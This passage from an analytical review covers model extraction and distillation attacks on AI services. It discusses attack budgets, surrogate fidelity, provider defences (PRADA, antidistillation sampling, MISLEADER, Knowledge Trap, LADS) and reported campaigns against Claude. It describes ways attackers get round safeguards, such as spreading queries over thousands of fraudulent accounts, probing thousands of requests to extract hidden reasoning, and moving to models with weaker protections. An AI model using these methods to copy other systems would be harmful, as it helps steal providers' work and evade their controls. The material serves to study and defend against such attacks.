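Teachers can also interfere with each other when they cover different subjects. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) combined teachers for mathematics, medicine and code, and found that each teacher's updates to the student's shared parameters could harm what the student had learned from another. It reduced the damage by giving more weight to tokens on which the teachers agreed and removing conflicting parts of the updates.

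*Open-MOPD* (2026) found little conflict among teachers of mathematics, code and instruction-following. Its measure of disagreement was below 0.49 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) on 95% of tokens, and the paper concluded that disagreement was unlikely to be the main obstacle. The two findings are compatible because teachers may agree on most tokens in a given text, yet training on mathematics can still change parameters that the student needs for medicine.

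An attacker who trains on victims' text also risks making the surrogate worse at other tasks. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) measured this effect with a student of 1.7 billion parameters and teachers of 8 billion. On one group of tasks, training on the teachers' answers recovered 99.3% of their gains but lowered the student's scores on tests outside those tasks by 14.8 points. On-policy distillation recovered only 73.3% of the gains but lowered those scores by 3.3 points. With teachers of the student's own size, training on answers lowered them by 5.4 points. These experiments were permitted, but an attacker would also train on answers, so the same forgetting is likely in extraction.

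### More accurate than every victim, but faithful to none

Suppose three victims each answer a two-class question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, and a surrogate learns to give the majority's answer. The calculation used for a vote among surrogates gives it an accuracy of 89.6%. The surrogate differs from the first victim whenever the other two disagree with it. On 12.8% of all inputs, the first victim is wrong and the other two are right, and on 3.2%, the first is right and the other two are wrong. The surrogate's fidelity to each victim is therefore 84%. A perfect copy of one victim would have 100% fidelity to it but only 80% accuracy.

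The gain in accuracy requires this loss of fidelity, because a surrogate can't correct a victim's mistake and also copy it. If the surrogate is more accurate than the victim,

fidelity ≤ 1 − (surrogate's accuracy − victim's accuracy)

Xu and colleagues measured only how often their surrogates matched human answers, but this limit still applies to their results. On financial texts, the surrogate of both services was 89.82% accurate, so its fidelity was at most 78.5% to Google and 68.9% to IBM. For surrogates of a single service, the limits were 84.5% for Google and 73.7% for IBM.

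Learning from several victims may therefore suit a thief who wants a better product. An attacker doing reconnaissance is better off with a separate surrogate of each victim, because a combined surrogate makes each victim's mistakes harder to find.

### When the victim is itself an ensemble

Unlike these methods, DivTheft extracts a single victim that consists of several models, such as a collection of decision trees. The attacker queries one service and receives the combined answer. Copying such a victim as if it were one smooth model can work badly, particularly because a decision tree's output changes in jumps, so DivTheft divides the work into smaller extraction tasks for the parts. Its surrogate is meant to reproduce one ensemble, not to combine the strengths of several independent victims, so its success doesn't show whether more victims raise accuracy.

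A provider can also use an ensemble to deliberately give an attacker conflicting labels. *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models* describes an ensemble whose members learn to give different predictions for inputs unlike the training data. Different members answer different queries, so an attacker who sends such inputs trains the surrogate on labels that follow no single decision boundary, without knowing which member gave which label. According to Georgia Tech's *New Model Defense Strategy Prevents Cloning*, this severely weakens extraction without making the service less accurate for ordinary users. An attacker whose queries resemble the training data should get far fewer conflicting labels, because the conflict depends on unusual inputs.

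## How defences change the number of queries, and what providers have observed

A provider can defend a model by making each answer less useful for training, so that an attacker needs more queries, or by limiting how many queries the attacker can send. Both approaches also affect honest customers, because a provider can rarely be sure which queries come from an attacker. Since February 2026, providers have published figures on real campaigns against language models, the largest of which involved more than 100 million queries.

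### Less detailed answers

The simplest defence is to return less information, by giving hard labels instead of soft ones or text without token probabilities. This can increase the number of queries an attacker needs more than 40-fold, as in the CIFAR-10 attack of Shi and colleagues, where 5,000 soft labels produced a better surrogate than 200,000 hard ones. This defence does much less against an attacker who has the victim's own training images. Shafran and colleagues found that hard labels for those images were almost as good as soft ones.

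Withholding confidence scores from attackers also withholds them from honest customers. A hospital may want a diagnostic model's confidence scores to decide which scans a doctor should check, and a developer may use token probabilities to find doubtful answers.

The reasoning a language model gives before its final answer is especially valuable for training, as the gains in *s1* from 1,000 of Gemini's worked solutions suggest. Google later hid this reasoning from Gemini's users, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* names fear of distillation as a likely reason. Anthropic's Claude models return only a summary of their reasoning, which makes it harder for honest developers to trace wrong answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), several companies still extracted the full reasoning, and one tested over 12,000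 different requests to find out which worked.

### Rate limits and prices

A rate limit doesn't change what an answer teaches, only how long it takes to collect enough answers. If an attacker has K accounts and each may send r queries a day, a budget of B queries takes

B / (K · r) days.

If a provider limits each account to 10,000 queries a day, one account would need 2,000 days to send the 20 million queries used in a data-free attack on CIFAR-10. A small attack on a language model uses 1,000 queries, which the account could send on the first day.

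Query limits therefore work best against data-free attacks on image classifiers, which need millions of queries. A limit would not have protected the language models that Liu and colleagues tested, because plain imitation gave about the same accuracy with 100 queries as with 10,000.

Raising prices has the same weakness. A tenfold increase would raise the cost of 5,000 image labels from $2.50 to $25, which would hardly deter a thief, but honest customers would also pay ten times as much.

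In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic and colleagues (2022) proposed making a customer's computer solve a puzzle before it receives an answer, with harder puzzles for queries that reveal more about the model. They reported that this increased an attacker's computing effort by up to 100 times and an ordinary user's by at most two. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has billed customers for some requests that its filters block, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. This makes repeated attempts expensive, but it also bills honest customers for requests that the filters block by mistake.

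### Detecting unusual queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues published one of the first detectors, PRADA, in 2019. They observed that the distances between an ordinary customer's queries tend to form a bell curve. PRADA measures how far each new query is from the nearest earlier one with the same label, and raises an alarm when these distances no longer fit the curve. Many attacks of the time made new queries by shifting old ones by a fixed step, which produced many nearly equal distances. The researchers reported that PRADA caught every extraction attack then known without a false alarm. It did badly against newer attacks on language models, missing all of QEDKS's queries in the October 2026 benchmark.

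*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer detectors that also change the answers. QUEEN tracks how sensitive a customer's queries are and starts to alter the model's scores once the pattern passes a threshold. D-ADD looks for accounts whose queries have an unusual distribution.

Detection is a particular problem for attackers who choose their queries carefully. The most useful inputs for training a surrogate are often ones few customers would send, such as images near a decision boundary or long series of questions about definitions. This is probably why two other detectors in the same benchmark caught QEDKS every time but rarely flagged queries taken from real users.

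An attacker who sends fewer queries may still be more likely to be detected. Suppose a selection rule cuts the number of queries from 1,500 to 1,000, and the provider examines them in groups of 50. If each group of natural queries has an independent 2% chance of raising an alarm, all 30 groups pass unnoticed 55% of the time. If the selected queries raise that chance to 10%, all 20 groups pass unnoticed only 12% of the time.

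Queries that look natural individually can still form an unnatural series. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request for careful data analysis, which is harmless on its own but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A large honest customer who runs one task thousands of times may produce a similar pattern, so a provider that relies on repetition alone would also flag ordinary business use.

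### Answers that teach less

A provider can also return complete answers but change them so that they make worse training material. Orekondy and colleagues did this for classifiers in 2019, by altering the returned probabilities to push a surrogate's training in the wrong direction. Savani and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). Before the victim picks a token, the provider estimates how much each candidate would increase a surrogate's loss on tasks such as mathematics if the surrogate trained on it. Since the provider doesn't have the attacker's surrogate, it makes the estimate with a model of its own. In simplified form, the victim then picks token t with a probability proportional to

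p(t) · e^(λ·Δ(t))

where p(t) is the token's ordinary probability, Δ(t) the estimated harm to the surrogate, and λ the strength of the defence. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and only the second would harm the surrogate, with Δ = 1. With λ = 0.5, the second token's probability rises from 40% to 52%.

A larger λ harms the surrogate more, but it also moves the victim's answers further from what they would otherwise have been, so honest customers get worse answers. In the October 2026 benchmark, the method lowered the accuracy of QEDKS's surrogate by 3.5 points and slightly raised that of SODA's.

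Trace rewriting instead edits the reasoning after the victim model has finished, with the aim of making the steps harder to learn from while keeping the final answer correct. In the same benchmark, it lowered surrogates' accuracy by less than a point. Honest customers still get correct answers, but they read an edited explanation rather than the model's original one.

Some providers could limit such changes to customers they suspect. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint US security advisory, recommends subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic first hid the safeguards against distillation in its Fable 5 model but made them visible after developers protested, according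 to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba*.

Other defences, such as the one Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed in 2020, give false answers to inputs unlike the training data. This harms honest customers whose inputs are unusual. When Shafran and colleagues altered a CIFAR-10 classifier in a similar way, it lost at least four points of accuracy.

### MISLEADER: an ensemble on the defender's side

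Some defences work only if the attacker's inputs look unusual. Cheng and colleagues (2025) designed *MISLEADER* to work without that assumption. They argue that modern models train on such varied data that few inputs are clearly unlike it.

With MISLEADER, the provider doesn't serve the original victim v. It trains a replacement f, and in outline the training minimises

L(f, v) − λ · L(s*, f)

where L measures the difference between two models' answers and s* is the surrogate that an attacker would get by training on f's answers. The first term keeps the replacement close to the victim on ordinary inputs. The second rewards answers that a surrogate finds hard to imitate. To compute it, the provider plays the attacker's part during training, using altered versions of its own data as queries.

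A single replacement might be hard to imitate only for the kind of surrogate used in this simulation, so the provider trains several replacements with different architectures and combines their answers into one. The provider makes each replacement by distilling the victim model, which is also how attackers copy it.

Running several models for each answer takes more computation than running one, and *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) counts MISLEADER among the defences that typically make a service worse for honest users. If the replacement gives honest customers the right class, it also gives the right class to an attacker who sends ordinary inputs, and enough correct labels will train an accurate classifier. A defence like this should therefore be better at protecting the victim's scores and individual mistakes than at preventing an attacker from matching its accuracy.

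### A trap made of useless facts

Dai and Dong's own defence, Knowledge Trap, tries to make attackers waste their query budget by steering them towards facts that are true but useless for the task they want to copy. An example in medicine is information about humoral pathology, the old theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids.

Dai and Dong had a language model propose such topics, then trained a test model on them and discarded any that changed its score by more than 0.02. They kept 1,500 topics each for medicine and finance, and linked every topic to three others that its answer mentions. The defence then works as follows:

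1. The provider gives each query a suspicion score based on its length, on words such as "define" and "explain", and on how many queries the session already contains.
2. Once the score passes a threshold, the provider adds a sentence to its answer that mentions one of the useless topics.
3. If the attacker asks about that topic, the answer mentions three more.

The trap works on attacks such as QEDKS because they follow up unfamiliar terms in the victim's answers, and a surrogate is likely to be uncertain about obsolete medicine.

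Dai and Dong also derive a lower bound on the share of the remaining queries that the attack wastes. If F questions are waiting in the attacker's queue, each added sentence introduces k useless ones, and n queries remain, the bound is

1 − (1 − k/(F + k))ⁿ

With F = 100, k = 3 and n = 100, this is 95%. The guarantee seems too strong, because the same expression gives the probability that at least one of n independent queries hits the trap, which is normally much higher than the share of queries that hit it.

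In tests with GPT-4.1 as the victim, Llama 3.1 8B as the surrogate and budgets of 100 to 2,000 queries, the trap reduced agreement between the two models by a modest 6.2% on average. QEDKS raised accuracy by 12 points on average in its own tests, so if the 6.2% means percentage points, the trap may remove about half of such an attack's gain. It works less well against attacks that don't base each query on the previous answer, such as plain imitation with a fixed list of queries.

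Dai and Dong found no loss of accuracy for honest users, but they used questions from the test sets to represent these users. If a student spends an hour asking a medical model to explain things, those queries may look more like an attacker's than the test questions do. The defence would do that student little harm because the sentences it adds are true, though they would be distracting. The suspicion score also depends on the attacker's total budget, which a provider would have to guess.

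### Queries spread over many accounts

Most of these defences judge each customer separately, so they weaken when one attacker uses many accounts. According to the Reuters report in The Standard, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), Anthropic in June 2026 attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer, to operators affiliated with Alibaba who used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer working with an AI model could easily exceed. Any per-account limit low enough to stop a campaign with this average would also have stopped ordinary customers.

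Banning accounts one at a time doesn't do much to stop extraction. Anthropic reports that one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced those it lost, and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. The company therefore looks for signs that accounts are linked, such as shared payment methods and synchronised activity, and tries to act against the whole group.

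Diao and colleagues designed their defence, LADS, for this situation. A language model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can give many different answers to the same question. An attacker learns more from 50 different answers than from the same answer 50 times. With LADS, the provider groups queries by meaning and counts each account's queries in each group. The group, the count and a secret key determine the random numbers used to draw the tokens. For example, all accounts get the same random numbers for their first question about triangles, and these change for an account's second question about triangles.

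A customer with a single account can't tell the difference, because each answer is drawn with the same probabilities as before and successive answers are still independent. But if 50 accounts each send the same question for the first time, they all get the same answer.

In the simplest version, which ignores differences between queries, K accounts with T answers each collect only T different answers instead of K·T. Diao and colleagues compared upper bounds on the generalisation gap, the difference between a surrogate's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. Apart from constants, the bounds are

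1/√(K·T) without the defence, and 1/√T with it.

For 50 accounts with 1,000 queries each, the defence makes the bound about seven times larger, and adding accounts no longer reduces it. The attacker would have to either take longer or send more queries from each account, which makes detection easier.

The researchers tested LADS on image models, with queries spread over 50 accounts, and on a Qwen3.5 language model with 397 billion parameters. Surrogates trained under the defence made worse images and did worse on mathematics and programming problems.

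The defence should have less effect on an attacker who asks about many subjects, since queries from different groups don't share random numbers. An attacker who collects one answer to each of a million different questions learns about as much with LADS as without it. Diao and colleagues therefore aim it at attackers who want one particular ability. LADS also has side effects for organisations. Colleagues with separate accounts might get identical answers to the same question, and a customer with permission to generate varied data through several accounts would get less variety.

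### The campaigns that providers have reported

Anthropic published its first figures in February 2026, when it attributed over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Its later counts are much larger:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not stated | February |
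| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not stated | February |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | not stated | February |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | June |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | September |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | September |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | September |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | September |
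| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | September |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding the counts would include some exchanges twice. If both counts are complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. This average is consistent with the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports. DeepSeek's count grew about eightyfold between February and September, but that could reflect better detection as well as more activity.

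Other providers have published less. Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI told a US congressional committee in February that Chinese companies used unauthorised resellers to access its models, and that they had moved from collecting reasoning to more elaborate methods that combine generating data, cleaning it and preference training.

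In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

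### Exchanges are not training examples

These counts come from the providers, mainly Anthropic. Anthropic says it identified the companies in its February post with high confidence from network addresses, request details and, in some cases, information from partners who had seen the same activity. The post describes this evidence but doesn't include the records, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips, a policy it already supported.

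Many of the exchanges also served purposes other than producing answers for a surrogate to imitate. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of about 3 million exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, Alibaba also used Claude for its own research and development, and Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period.

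The counts exclude training data that a company gets indirectly. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so its query budget for those answers was zero. Those people chose their own questions, so their requests would have looked natural to a detector.

The size of a campaign doesn't show how many queries it needed. The companies wanted many abilities at once, including programming, tool use and reasoning, and large companies can afford to collect more than they use. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests it wanted answers from the newest model as well as a large number of answers. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but gives no number.

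It is also unclear how much the companies gained. Interconnects treats the performance benefit of distilling American models as the central open question. Measuring that benefit would require comparing a company's model with one trained the same way but without Claude's answers, because the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the model improved.

### Replies and criticism

Alibaba and Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked them about Anthropic's accusations. Computer Weekly asked three of the accusers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, how the Chinese companies' use of other people's intellectual property differed from their own. None had replied by the time of publication.

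According to the article, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of more than seven million pirated books, and OpenAI faced a dozen copyright cases in New York. Anthropic has argued in its defence that training on copyrighted works is fair use. This criticism concerns the companies' consistency and does not affect the evidence for the campaigns. Using fraudulent accounts and stolen credentials, as Anthropic describes, would also be a separate wrong from copying answers.

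### The claimed cut of 90 to 99%

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had reduced the number of reasoning tokens extracted in distillation attacks by about 90 to 99%, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The figure doesn't cover ordinary answers.

According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning data between accounts, blocks extraction attempts with a two-stage classifier, and penalises persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. The company says it turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and gave up the revenue from it.

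Defences also cause problems for honest customers. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which could mean wrongly blocking up to 1,000 of every million honest requests. Clubic reports that several developers had to change their software to work with the new restrictions.

No outside auditor has confirmed the reduction. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that Anthropic measured it on its own platform, so the attackers may have moved to other providers. There is some evidence that attackers do this, as Anthropic had earlier observed Zhipu's staff switch from Fable to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Clubic adds that Anthropic doesn't know how long the new measures will remain effective.

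Even a 99% reduction may leave enough data for a narrow purpose. It would cut the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba to about 1.5 million, roughly 25 times the 59,000 answers from which *s1* selected its 1,000 examples. Anthropic says it has banned some networks within two hours of a campaign's start, but at Alibaba's peak rate, a campaign could complete about 250,000 exchanges in that time.
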